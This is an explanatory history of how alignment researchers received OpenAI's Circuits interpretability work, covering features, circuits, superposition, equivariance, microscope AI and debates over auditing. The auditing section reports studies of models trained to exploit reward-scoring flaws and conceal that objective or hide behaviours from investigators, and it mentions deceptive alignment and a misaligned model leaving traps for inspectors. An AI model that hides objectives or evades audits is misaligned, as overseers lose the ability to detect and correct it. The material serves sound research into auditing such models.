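# How AI alignment researchers received OpenAI's Circuits work, 2019–2021

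## What was the Circuits work, and who in AI alignment was reading it?

Circuits was a research project at OpenAI that tried to explain how an artificial neural network works by studying its smallest parts, one neuron and one connection at a time. It belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, which writers in 2019 also called transparency. The researchers worked mainly on a program that sorts photographs, and their early findings concerned such things as curves, dogs and cars. Some of their readers worked on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. But many alignment researchers care most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

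### The Clarity team and its network

Chris Olah led OpenAI's Clarity team and had earlier worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. In 2018 he began trying to explain individual neurons through the connections that feed into them. His colleague Gabriel Goh worked out the mechanisms behind several more neurons, and Nick Cammarata then applied the approach to much larger groups of them.

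Their main subject was InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through. It learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which about a hundred of the categories are breeds of dog. Each neuron does a small calculation. It multiplies the outputs of neurons in the layer before it by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero:

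output = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the a's are the earlier outputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the network produces the right labels, so nobody writes down what a given neuron is for. The Clarity team wanted to work that out after training.

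The Circuits researchers published in Distill, an online machine-learning journal that Olah had founded and that supported interactive diagrams. The Circuits thread was a growing set of short articles, with room for commentary from experts in neighbouring fields and a chat channel open to anyone.

### The three claims of "Zoom In"

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues opened the Circuits thread with *Zoom In* (2020), which made three claims that they called speculative. They modeled this format on the three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and one was badly wrong. The OpenAI group thought it worth stating a strong version of their own views even though they might also be wrong.

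Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks and that people can understand them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a floppy ear. Mathematically, it is a direction, computed as a weighted sum of the outputs of all the neurons in a layer. The simplest case is a single neuron, where every other neuron has a weight of zero. To find out what a neuron detects, the researchers used feature visualization, which generates an input that strongly activates it. Everything in the resulting picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the method shows causation and not only correlation. They then checked which real photographs activated the neuron, in case it had a second trigger that the generated picture had missed. Many researchers doubted that such neurons detected what they seemed to detect, and some held that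 image models detect little beyond texture. Olah and colleagues acknowledged this disagreement and based their own view on thousands of hours spent examining neurons.

The authors also claimed that people can understand circuits. A circuit is a group of features and the weights connecting them, which together carry out a computation. The circuits they studied usually had fewer than a dozen features. Claims about circuits this small can be tested, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

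Universality is the claim that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues said they had only anecdotal evidence for it. They had seen a couple of simple features recur in several image models, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. If universality failed, they wrote, circuits research could continue, but it would have to focus on a few models that were especially important to society and hope that those stopped changing every year. Universality was the claim with the least support, and it mattered a good deal to anyone interested mainly in future models.

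### Reading an algorithm off the weights

An easy example of what the Circuits work called reading an algorithm off the weights is a neuron in the middle-to-late part of InceptionV1 that detects cars. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The connection between two neurons is therefore a grid of numbers, one for each relative position. The car neuron responds to wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and to windows at the top. Anyone who already knows which earlier neurons detect wheels and which detect windows can see where the grids are positive and write down the rule that windows go above wheels. Without that knowledge, they couldn't read the rule from the grids, so the claim about circuits depends heavily on the claim about features.

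The dog-head circuit is more elaborate. It runs across four layers and lets the network recognize a dog's head whichever way the dog is facing.

1. Some neurons respond to dog features facing left. A mirror-image set responds to the same features facing right.
2. Over three layers, the left-facing and right-facing pathways stay separate and inhibit each other, so that signs of a left-facing head push down the right-facing response. Position counts as well. Neurons for a head joined to a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side.
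3. Neurons at the end of the circuit take excitation from both pathways, and so respond to a head facing either way. The areas that excite them stretch out from the centre in a different direction for each pathway, which lets the two possible snouts meet at the same point.

"Zoom In" calls this pattern "unioning over cases" and describes it as striking because training could have produced something much cruder, a neuron that fires at any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The paper acknowledges gaps in its account, including other, more direct connections that reach the head detectors without passing through the left and right pathways. It also leaves for a later article the obvious experiment of editing the weights to see whether the circuit behaves as described, so in March 2020 the published case for the dog-head circuit rested on inspection.

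Alignment researchers had already heard of the dog-head circuit. Four months before "Zoom In", Evan Hubinger (2019) had explained Olah's thinking to them in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and a footnote to the post gives the circuit as an example of one that appears in many different models. That claim goes further than the comparison in "Zoom In", which covers only two simple kinds of feature, curve detectors and detectors for a boundary between coarse and fine detail.

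### Polysemantic neurons

All of this works best when each neuron represents one thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization of that neuron produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bonnets, which share no hidden property.

Weights are hard to interpret when neurons have several meanings. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight has to cover 25 possible relationships between meanings. A positive weight might be there because of cats or because of cars, and nobody can tell which from the number.

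The car detector suggests where such neurons come from. InceptionV1 has a neuron dedicated to cars in one layer, but in the next layer the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and thought it was a way to save space. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons, and later layers can still separate them as long as features that share neurons, such as dogs and cars, rarely appear together.

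Neurons with more than one meaning were a serious problem for the whole programme, as "Zoom In" acknowledged. The Circuits team hoped that researchers might "unfold" a trained network into one with a single meaning per neuron, or train networks that never mixed meanings to begin with. In March 2020, there was no working method for doing either.

### The Alignment Forum and the Alignment Newsletter

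Most of the public response from alignment researchers is on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and the Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018. According to the Forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, several hundred researchers had by then contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments. Only some 50 to 100 members could post without review. Everyone else could write on LessWrong, where all Forum posts also appeared, and members could promote the best of that writing to the Forum. The comments under a Forum post therefore come from a filtered group of people who already took AI risk seriously, and don't show what machine-learning researchers in general thought.

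The Forum's moderators "curate" a post by moving it to the top of the front page and emailing it to everyone who has signed up for curated posts. Ben Pace, one of the site's developers, curated Hubinger's post. The Forum also holds a yearly review, in which users nominate posts from an earlier year, write new assessments of them and vote. Hubinger's post went through the review of 2019 posts, so reviewers had about a year of further Circuits work to judge it by.

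Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018. Each week it summarized new papers and posts, and many of the summaries ended with an opinion under the summarizer's own name. Shah included these because, in his view, authors think their own ideas are important and write that way, so readers benefit from hearing from someone who did not do the work. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reports that in September 2019 it had eight active summarizers and offered to pay all of them. The newsletter had 889 subscribers in April 2019 and more than 2,400 two years later, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry. Shah guessed in 2019 that the field itself could account for only 100 to 200 subscribers. A reader told him that year that he avoided strongly negative opinions, so gentle treatment of a paper in the newsletter is only weak evidence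 that he had no serious doubts about it.

### Hubinger and Shah

Both men already knew something about the subject. Hubinger was an intern at OpenAI from June to September 2019, but he worked on theoretical safety questions under the researcher Paul Christiano, not with Clarity. He then moved to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, as he announced in *What I'll be doing at MIRI*. His CV dates the new job from November 2019, the month of the Olah post, and lists the post as MIRI work. He wrote it after long exchanges with Olah, and "Zoom In" thanks him among many others. He was therefore well informed about what Olah believed, but not fully independent in judging it.

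Shah was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, throughout 2019. CHAI (2020) announced in July 2020 that he had taken a job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021) places him on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team by 1 January 2021. He knew Olah's research before Hubinger wrote about it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an August 2019 interview, he brings up feature visualization to explain how people might come to understand advanced AI. One of his interviewers, an independent researcher, had not heard of Olah's work.

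That gap in awareness fits Olah's comment under Hubinger's post. He wrote that if his views seemed new to alignment researchers, the credit belonged to "a separate intellectual community loosely clustered around Distill". Goh also answered technical questions in the comments. MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* quotes an unnamed MIRI researcher who liked the post and found Olah's take on transparency "good to see", though the editor warned that such remarks did not represent a consensus.

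### Three terms from the alignment debate

These readers had their own vocabulary, some of it only months old. A mesa-optimizer, for example, is a trained model that itself searches for ways to meet an objective, which may differ from the one it was trained on. Evolution is a rough parallel, since it selected for reproduction but produced people who plan for many other goals. Hubinger and four co-authors introduced the idea of a mesa-optimizer in "Risks from Learned Optimization", whose first instalments MIRI announced in June 2019.

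Deceptive alignment is when a model behaves as its trainers want only because it is hiding a different objective. Good behaviour in tests does not rule this out, which is one reason to examine a model's internals.

Continuous takeoff is the view that AI capabilities will rise without a sudden jump, leaving time to find and fix problems. Shah held a version of this view. He argued in the AI Impacts interview that if progress was gradual, AI systems would probably fail in survivable ways before they could fail catastrophically, and that developers would learn from those failures.

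### From November 2019 to March 2021

- **1 November 2019:** Hubinger publishes his account of Olah's views on the Alignment Forum.
- **10 March 2020:** Olah and colleagues publish "Zoom In" in Distill, and Hubinger posts about it on the Forum the same day.
- **Later in 2020:** The Alignment Newsletter summarizes the three claims in issue 111.
- **1 February 2021:** LessWrong announces the results of the vote on posts from 2019.
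- **March 2021:** Goh and colleagues publish "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks", on a newer OpenAI model called CLIP that matches images with captions. Shah, now at DeepMind, covers it in issue 142 together with the Circuits articles that had come out since "Zoom In".

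## Why did Olah and Hubinger think interpretability mattered for AGI safety, and who objected?

Before November 2019, Olah had published little about how his research might help make AGI safe. Hubinger wrote *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* to fill that gap. He warned that everything in it was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs, but Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments.

Pace, who curated the post, liked its new ideas and thought that explaining someone else's worldview was good practice in itself. A reviewer writing as orthonormal valued the content but found the genre a "weird intellectual ghostwriting". Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, nominated the post for the review of 2019 because he thought the LessWrong safety community underrated this way of thinking. His own review was more mixed. Hubinger had listed four benefits of interpretability in Olah's order of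 importance. Filan accepted auditing, deliberate design and feedback on a model's reasoning, but had doubts about the last, microscope AI.

### Auditing

Olah argued that interpretability lets developers look inside a model before they release it and see what it has learned. If it has learned a dangerous goal instead of the one they intended, they can discard it and train another. Ideally they would repeat this check as they built more capable systems, to find problems early. Hubinger added that this works only if the model isn't trying to deceive the tools, so auditing models this way was a better answer to accidental failures of training than to deceptive alignment.

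The Clarity team wanted to find problems reliably, and measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for example by making it label images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. A second researcher, given only the altered network, had to work out exactly what had changed by using interpretability tools, without looking at cases where the network went wrong. Olah hoped success would carry over to alignment problems. Hubinger reported no results from the game, and Filan asked in his review how the auditors had done since.

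Pace doubted that a bit more transparency would bring a bit more security. Olah thought that researchers could in principle translate a network into code that people can read, perhaps as much code as the whole Linux kernel. Pace called this "breathtakingly ambitious and incredibly useful", but pointed out that a large program that was not designed to be secure is very hard to secure, even when people can read its code.

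The best-known successor to the auditing game came from Anthropic, the AI company that Olah helped to found after he left OpenAI. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues described how one group trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its trainers scored it, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective investigated the model, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some teams had used interpretability tools productively. The 2019 rules were stricter because they allowed only interpretability tools.

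Four teams are too few to show which tools matter, and people cannot replay a game once they know the answer. So Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 follow-up that Hubinger co-wrote, tested AI agents on the same game. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, and they needed both the search and the interpretability tools to win. This is good evidence for Olah's first argument, although the researchers also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may overstate the agents' ability.

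A larger test was less favourable. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, examined each one 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not look inside the model. That tool used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

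Interpretability tools helped with some models. When the researchers had taught the behaviour through written descriptions and used the weaker of two methods to suppress confessions, the tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than with conversation alone. Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the mixed meanings that troubled the Circuits team, gave little benefit overall, but they did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified the scepticism in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder and in 1 of 16 without one. With two of the tools that didn't use the model's internals, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs each.

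The investigator was part of the problem, since it often had relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. A more capable one might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning, not to fool tools that read their internals, so even these results don't test Hubinger's condition about deception.

### Deliberate design and feedback on reasoning

Olah's second hope was that developers would stop building models by trial and error. If they understood why a model worked, they could improve it deliberately and would know more about how it might fail. He also expected standards to change. Someone who has only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but after watching an engineer analyse a structure, they will notice when nobody has done the analysis. In the same way, researchers who partly understood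 their models might become alarmed by what they still didn't understand.

The third benefit was feedback on how a model reaches its answers. Developers normally train a model by scoring its output, but with good enough tools they could also score its internal process, much as teachers ask students to show their work. The Clarity team was also developing "model diffing", a way to compare two models by the concepts they use. Hubinger thought an overseer could use it to follow how a model changed during training.

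If developers train a model against their interpretability tools, the model may learn only to look right. Olah and his co-authors had raised this danger themselves in an earlier article, "Building Blocks of Interpretability", and Hubinger repeated it. Such training also makes a clean result from the same tools weaker evidence in a later audit.

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, had a more practical objection. He thought that translating a network into code, reading the code and then giving feedback through further training amounted to "programming by nudging", a very inefficient way to write a program. He also asked what it would mean for the translation to be faithful, since networks work with continuous quantities and ordinary code is discrete. Goh answered that it would mean the interpretable version could replace the original with no effect on accuracy. He added that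 people can understand numerical algorithms, and that the team was already attempting this on a fairly sophisticated vision model. He did not address the complaint about inefficiency.

### Microscope AI

Many alignment researchers assumed that advanced AI would consist of agents, systems that act in the world to get results. Olah thought developers might instead be able to train a model to predict data, inspect what it had learned, and let people use that knowledge to decide what to do. Cammarata coined the name "microscope AI" for this approach, and Olah credited much of the idea to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen. Hubinger explained it using Google Translate. People normally use it for its translations, but with microscope AI they would look inside the model for the knowledge of language it had learned.

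Olah agreed that agents would probably be more competitive, and he was mostly counting on the other three benefits. Hubinger described one situation in which developers might keep using microscopes for a while. If the leading group of AI developers were well ahead of the next and had very good interpretability tools, it could avoid using agents, perhaps for long enough to learn how to align them.

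A commenter called Ofer asked whether this assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards for their actions, are more dangerous than models trained to predict. Olah said yes. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, contrasted microscopes with oracles, AI systems that answer questions. An oracle needs some incentive to give useful answers, but microscopes "cannot help but understand". Olah called this eloquent. Ofer was unconvinced, because developers have to train a microscope too, and a model trained to predict the next word also has an incentive to produce certain answers. Ofer argued that a model becomes a microscope only through how people use it after training, so it is no safer than the training was.

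Gurkenglas proposed telling the model almost nothing about the universe, for example by having it learn an abstract game, so that it could not tailor an attack to human beings. Steven Byrnes, who also wrote about AGI safety, replied that such a model might be safer but would be far less useful, since it would never learn what causes Alzheimer's disease. He thought a microscope was safe if the model did not work out the effects of its own outputs, because it then could not manipulate anyone. No agent can have this property, since even a robot vacuum cleaner has to predict what its movements will do. Byrnes was optimistic that such a model could be trained safely, but he considered the question open. Even if developers trained it in a sealed bunker, a misaligned model could leave traps for whoever later inspected its hard drive. Hubinger agreed that training on prediction seemed much safer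 than reinforcement learning and that concerns remained.

Filan questioned whether microscopes worked at all, and he suggested the board game go as a test. By then, players had spent a couple of years with programs stronger than AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional. They had studied the programs' moves and estimated chances of winning, and used them to change their openings and review their games. But Filan knew of no new go knowledge gained from looking inside a program, although researchers had tried some visualization. People did not even know whether the programs had learned the mathematics of the late endgame, the one part of go that mathematicians have worked out satisfactorily. He conceded that perhaps nobody had tried hard enough.

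Researchers later tried with chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied a DeepMind program that taught itself the game without human examples. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and picks the line it rates best. The researchers looked for directions in the network's activations that scored at least as high along the chosen line as along worse ones:

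minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here v is the direction, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the better and worse lines. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, favours a direction that involves few neurons. Such a direction is close to a feature in the Circuits sense, except that it describes a plan over several moves. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

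The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that had not already learned it. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because positions from human games could account for them just as well as positions from AlphaZero's own games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. They solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

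| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24. They did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues called this a proof of concept. The sample was tiny, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The weaker version of AlphaZero learned more from concept examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, but Schut and colleagues didn't test whether the same was true of the grandmasters.

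This partly answers Filan. In 2019, Ofer had asked where AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught go program, would fall on Olah's graph of interpretability against model strength. Olah, who called his answer "wild speculation", guessed that it had concepts human players lacked and hoped that people could understand them with effort. The chess results fit that guess, but the method produced no written account of any concept, and the researchers struggled to say what two example positions had in common. They used the network's internals to choose the lessons, and the players then learned from AlphaZero's moves, much as go players had learned from go programs for years. AlphaZero is a game-playing agent trained by reinforcement learning, so the study has no bearing on whether developers could safely train a powerful predictor.

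### Changing machine learning

Deliberate design and microscopes both depended on machine-learning researchers changing what they work on. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger described a field that rewarded people for beating the best benchmark score, whether or not they knew why their model did better. Olah wanted much of the field to work on understanding models instead, which would include cataloguing the circuits that appear in different networks.

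Olah had two plans for drawing researchers into interpretability. The first was to win over existing researchers, since the field offered easy early discoveries and a traditional kind of science that didn't require a large laboratory's computing power. These researchers still needed publications that would count towards a job, and Distill was created partly to provide them. The second was to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study circuits and pathways in living things. Olah thought they would find funding, and that experiments would be much easier to run on artificial networks.

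Filan was intrigued by the idea that small groups could contribute, but thought interpretability still took too much effort for the academic reward. In 2025 Amodei was still making the same appeals to neuroscientists and to academics with little computing power, and complaining that interpretability got less attention than new models.

### The dispute over capabilities

If interpretability helps people build better models, it may also bring dangerous AI sooner. Hubinger wrote that interpretability would probably speed up AI progress and that Olah accepted this drawback. Olah thought the outcome depended on whether deliberate design could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many network designs. If it could, AI would advance faster, but developers would understand what they were building. Otherwise, interpretability would do little to speed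 up progress but would still be useful for auditing.

Raemon, another commenter, distrusted this as a "clever argument". He imagined a world in which nobody could build general intelligence from opaque systems, but people who understood their systems moderately well could build it without being able to make it safe. In that world, some understanding would be worse than none. Hubinger thought this scenario unlikely, because evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search and opaque methods were already powerful. He expected interpretability to open up additional routes to AGI that would be easier to align. Some might be shorter, but if developers were going to take the shortest route anyway, he thought it better for that route to be a safer one.

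Shah thought Raemon had the burden of proof the wrong way round. He argued that engineers usually make things do what they want by understanding how the parts work, so the direct effect of understanding AI better is that people build AI that does what they intend. Raemon's worry was a second-order effect, which needs extra assumptions about a dangerous middle zone and about which side of it the field is on. Shah gave such arguments rapidly less weight with each additional step. He also thought this one proved too much, because it implied that if capable but unsafe systems come first, everyone dies anyway, unless researchers race through the middle zone or keep their work secret until they know how to make it safe.

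Byrnes proposed separating two kinds of understanding. The first kind, which includes the Circuits work, is understanding what a particular trained model is doing, and he thought this was great for safety. The second is understanding why one design or training method works better than another, which he thought mostly helps capabilities.

Olah replied that many people expected interpretability to speed up capabilities. Researchers usually learn little more from an experiment than whether a model's score went up or down, and they could learn far more by looking inside the model. In InceptionV1, for instance, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, which suggests that adding neurons there would improve that ability. But while his team was thinking this through, someone else added layers, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results. Because trial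 and error was so hard to beat, Olah expected interpretability to help with safety well before it sped up capabilities. He said he would be more cautious if that changed.

This reassurance was hard to reconcile with Olah's plan to reform the field. He had asked respected machine-learning researchers what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all wanted it to show them how to improve their models. He concluded that interpretability would grow much faster once it could do that, but acknowledged that it would then also help advance capabilities.

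### Shah's condition

Shah's case for interpretability depended on continuous takeoff, and he told Raemon that his engineering outlook would not be very accurate if capabilities jumped. He had already stated this condition in October 2019, replying to a commenter who thought people were optimistic about interpretability by default. Shah said that interpretability was unlikely to be enough for anyone who expected a sudden jump or wanted a proof that an AGI was safe. If progress was gradual, he thought ordinary engineering practice should work well, and inspecting the system was an obvious part of that. He added that engineering makes things very reliable but never perfect, so people also had to be able to survive the first failure. He suspected that Olah and Hubinger would not defend interpretability on these grounds.

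Another participant argued that an occasional wrong reading of a network need not be a disaster. Engineers design bridges with simplified physics, and a bridge does not seek out the cases where the simplification fails. The participant later accepted that a deceptive model might seek out such cases.

The original sceptic became more hopeful that interpretability could help people notice when an AI was misaligned, but still doubted that it could help them solve the problem, because companies under competitive pressure might deploy a misaligned AI anyway. Shah thought that society would then have to coordinate well enough to stop using it. He also agreed that interpretability would not help if every AI faithfully served its users while competition drove those users to give up everything they valued except productivity.

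## What did Hubinger and the Alignment Newsletter make of the published results?

The 2019 debate was mostly about what interpretability might one day do for AGI safety. "Zoom In" gave alignment researchers results to evaluate, and Hubinger recommended it on the Alignment Forum the day it came out.

### Hubinger on "Zoom In"

Hubinger had already described Olah's wish for machine learning to become more like a natural science, with understanding as its first aim. He thought "Zoom In" was a big step in that direction because its three claims, about features, circuits and universality, were specific enough to test. Once researchers had established that networks contain meaningful circuits, finding a new one would be a legitimate discovery that others could build on. Such discoveries would be especially valuable if universality held, because researchers could then learn something about many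 networks from a circuit found in one.

He quoted a long passage from the article about how to judge interpretability research, a field with no agreed standard. Some researchers wanted to score methods on a benchmark, and others wanted to test them on users. Olah's group preferred the standard of natural science, which is to make a claim about a particular network and then look for evidence that it is false. This is very hard for a whole network but practical for a circuit of a few neurons, and for the smallest circuits a claim becomes a question of mathematics. Such a claim covers very little of what the model does, but Olah's group hoped that, with enough effort, people could break claims about a model's behaviour down into claims about its circuits.

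Hubinger was "very excited" about the published results, and he repeated his 2019 claim that the dog-head circuit is common across networks, although "Zoom In" had not shown this. He didn't argue in his post that circuits would make AGI safer, but readers raised that question in the comments.

The Clarity team soon ran the kind of test that "Zoom In" had put off. Later in 2020, Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right, as his account of the circuit would predict.

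### The newsletter before 2021

Issue 72 of the Alignment Newsletter covered Hubinger's 2019 post soon after it appeared, under "Miscellaneous". A contributor credited as Matthew wrote the summary and the opinion. He called transparency tools his best guess for how to avoid "deception and catastrophic planning". He was most hopeful about auditing and feedback on a model's reasoning, and was more hopeful than Hubinger that auditing could deal with deception. He was more pessimistic about microscope AI, which he thought would require changing the whole field's incentives. Shah added his own opinion to two other contributors' summaries in that issue, but not to Matthew's.

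In issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah summarized the interview he had given AI Impacts in August 2019. He guessed that AI systems would become easier to interpret as they came to use human concepts. He thought sufficiently intelligent systems would probably find better concepts that were alien to people, but he expected a system ten times as intelligent as a human to still use mostly understandable ones. People could then delegate aligning even stronger systems to AI at that level. Shah noted that his view was very similar to Olah's, which he hadn't known about when he gave the interview.

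Two people had therefore reached the same guess separately, though Shah already knew Olah's research and neither could test the guess on a highly capable model. Shah also wrote that specific predictions like this one contributed little to his optimism. He was optimistic mostly because he expected warning signs that machine-learning researchers would not ignore, and because he found the arguments for AI risk inconclusive.

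By August 2020, the Circuits thread had three articles. Issue 111 of the Alignment Newsletter included them in its highlights, where a contributor credited as Nicholas described them in detail. The Clarity team had sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 and worked out what most of them did. In the first layer, 85% of the neurons detect simple edges or contrasts between colours. The fourth layer has detectors for curves, fur and eyes, and the fifth has neurons that combine several simpler features to find the boundary between two objects.

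The team could not yet explain some of what it found. Curve and line detectors in several models also respond to small lines at right angles to the main one, like the teeth of a comb. This might come from wheel spokes in the training photographs, it might help the network detect fur, or it might be a side effect with no use.

Nicholas was "largely convinced" that people could understand most of neural networks in this way. That was a generous conclusion, because the 1,056 neurons came only from the early layers of one network, where the features are simplest, though he said the main open question was whether the approach would scale. He wanted a numerical measure of interpretability so that researchers could track it in each year's best vision model. He also hoped better tools would help people improve network designs, but didn't mention the worry that this could speed up dangerous AI.

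### Seven kinds of evidence about a neuron

Shah returned to the Circuits thread in issue 142, in March 2021, this time with an opinion of his own. Like Nicholas, he listed seven ways to check what a neuron does. For a curve detector, they work like this:

1. Feature visualization produces an image of a curve at a particular angle.
2. The photographs in the training data that activate the neuron most contain curves at the same angle.
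3. Researchers draw artificial curves with many angles and degrees of bend, and the neuron responds most to the ones they expect.
4. Researchers gradually rotate an image that activates the neuron. Its response fades as the detector for the next angle takes over.
5. The weights leading into the neuron combine line detectors and earlier curve detectors in a way that ought to detect a curve.
6. Later neurons use its output for shapes made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
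7. Researchers choose a set of weights by hand, based on their explanation, and check that the result detects curves.

The first four methods concern what makes the neuron fire. The other three depend on understanding the circuit around it, so Shah counted their success as evidence for the claim about circuits as well as the one about features. He wrote that universality still had only anecdotal support.

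*Curve Detectors*, the third article in the thread, presents the dispute over whether features are meaningful as decisive, which is why the Clarity team examined a few neurons so closely. If every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, people might be able to reverse-engineer a network completely. The article was probably Shah's favourite in the thread. It devotes about 7,000 words to ten neurons, and he found it interesting throughout. He wrote that the first three kinds of evidence often convinced him, and that the authors then gave three more.

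He was also struck by how much it helped to label each neuron with its feature visualization, much as informative variable names help a programmer follow code. When two connected neurons are both labeled, a researcher can look at the weights between them and see part of the algorithm.

Anyone might have guessed that an image classifier would detect curves, so Shah saw some extra value in the article on high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Nobody had proposed such neurons beforehand, and the team came across them by using its tools.

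### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

The seventh method is the most demanding. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) applied it to the whole curve-detecting algorithm. Olah wrote a small program that filled in a network's weights, and he did not look at the original weights while writing it. His network had hundreds of neurons in five layers and about 50,000 parameters, the numbers that training would normally set.

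The algorithm builds curves in stages. The earliest neurons are Gabor filters, which detect short edges at particular angles. Later neurons combine these into rough lines, then into proper lines and slight curves, and finally into full curves. At each stage, the weights are positive where an earlier shape lies along the outline of the new one. When the team tested both networks on artificial curves, the handmade neurons responded much as the originals did across a range of sizes and angles, but they were less robust to colours and textures.

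Shah called this a powerful validation that at least one author really understood the curve detectors. He was right to say only "at least one". *Curve Circuits* credits Olah with the earliest account of how curves are built from lines, so he knew the circuit about as well as anyone could. The test leaves open whether a newcomer could rebuild it from the published explanation. The lack of robustness also means that the simple account of lines and curves omits some of what the original network learned to do.

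### Equivariance

Nobody could have worked through 50,000 unrelated numbers. The team managed it because the network repeats itself. It has ten curve detectors that all work in roughly the same way, each tuned to a different angle. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, called this kind of repetition equivariance, a term from mathematics:

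f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is a patch of an image and f(x) is the list of ten responses to it. On the left, g rotates the patch, and on the right, it moves each response to the detector for the new angle. The equation holds if both sides give the same list, which means that rotating the patch only changes which detector fires.

The weights have a matching symmetry:

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

W is the weight between two neurons, and T replaces a neuron with its rotated copy. If an early curve detector excites a later one at the same angle, the rotated copy of the first excites the rotated copy of the second just as strongly. Someone who understands one of these circuits therefore understands the rest. Shah estimated that this symmetry reduced the amount to explain by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of roughly 1,000 parameters.

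Rotation is only one form of equivariance. InceptionV1 also has circle detectors at many sizes, colour detectors in many hues, and mirror-image pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Olah and colleagues found some equivariance in every model they had studied that was trained on natural images. They also trained a network in which they forced half the neurons to have 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly, but it still learned its own versions of the curve, boundary and fur detectors. They saw this as a successful prediction, and valued it because researchers who rely on looking at pictures can easily fool themselves.

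In InceptionV1, the symmetry is only approximate, and some families of neurons lack a copy needed to complete the pattern. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes a search for such copies using sparse autoencoders, which are tools for separating meanings mixed together in the same neurons. The search found additional curve detectors that filled earlier gaps and weren't apparent in any single neuron. The network was therefore more regular than it had looked in 2020, and studying it one neuron at a time had hidden some of that regularity.

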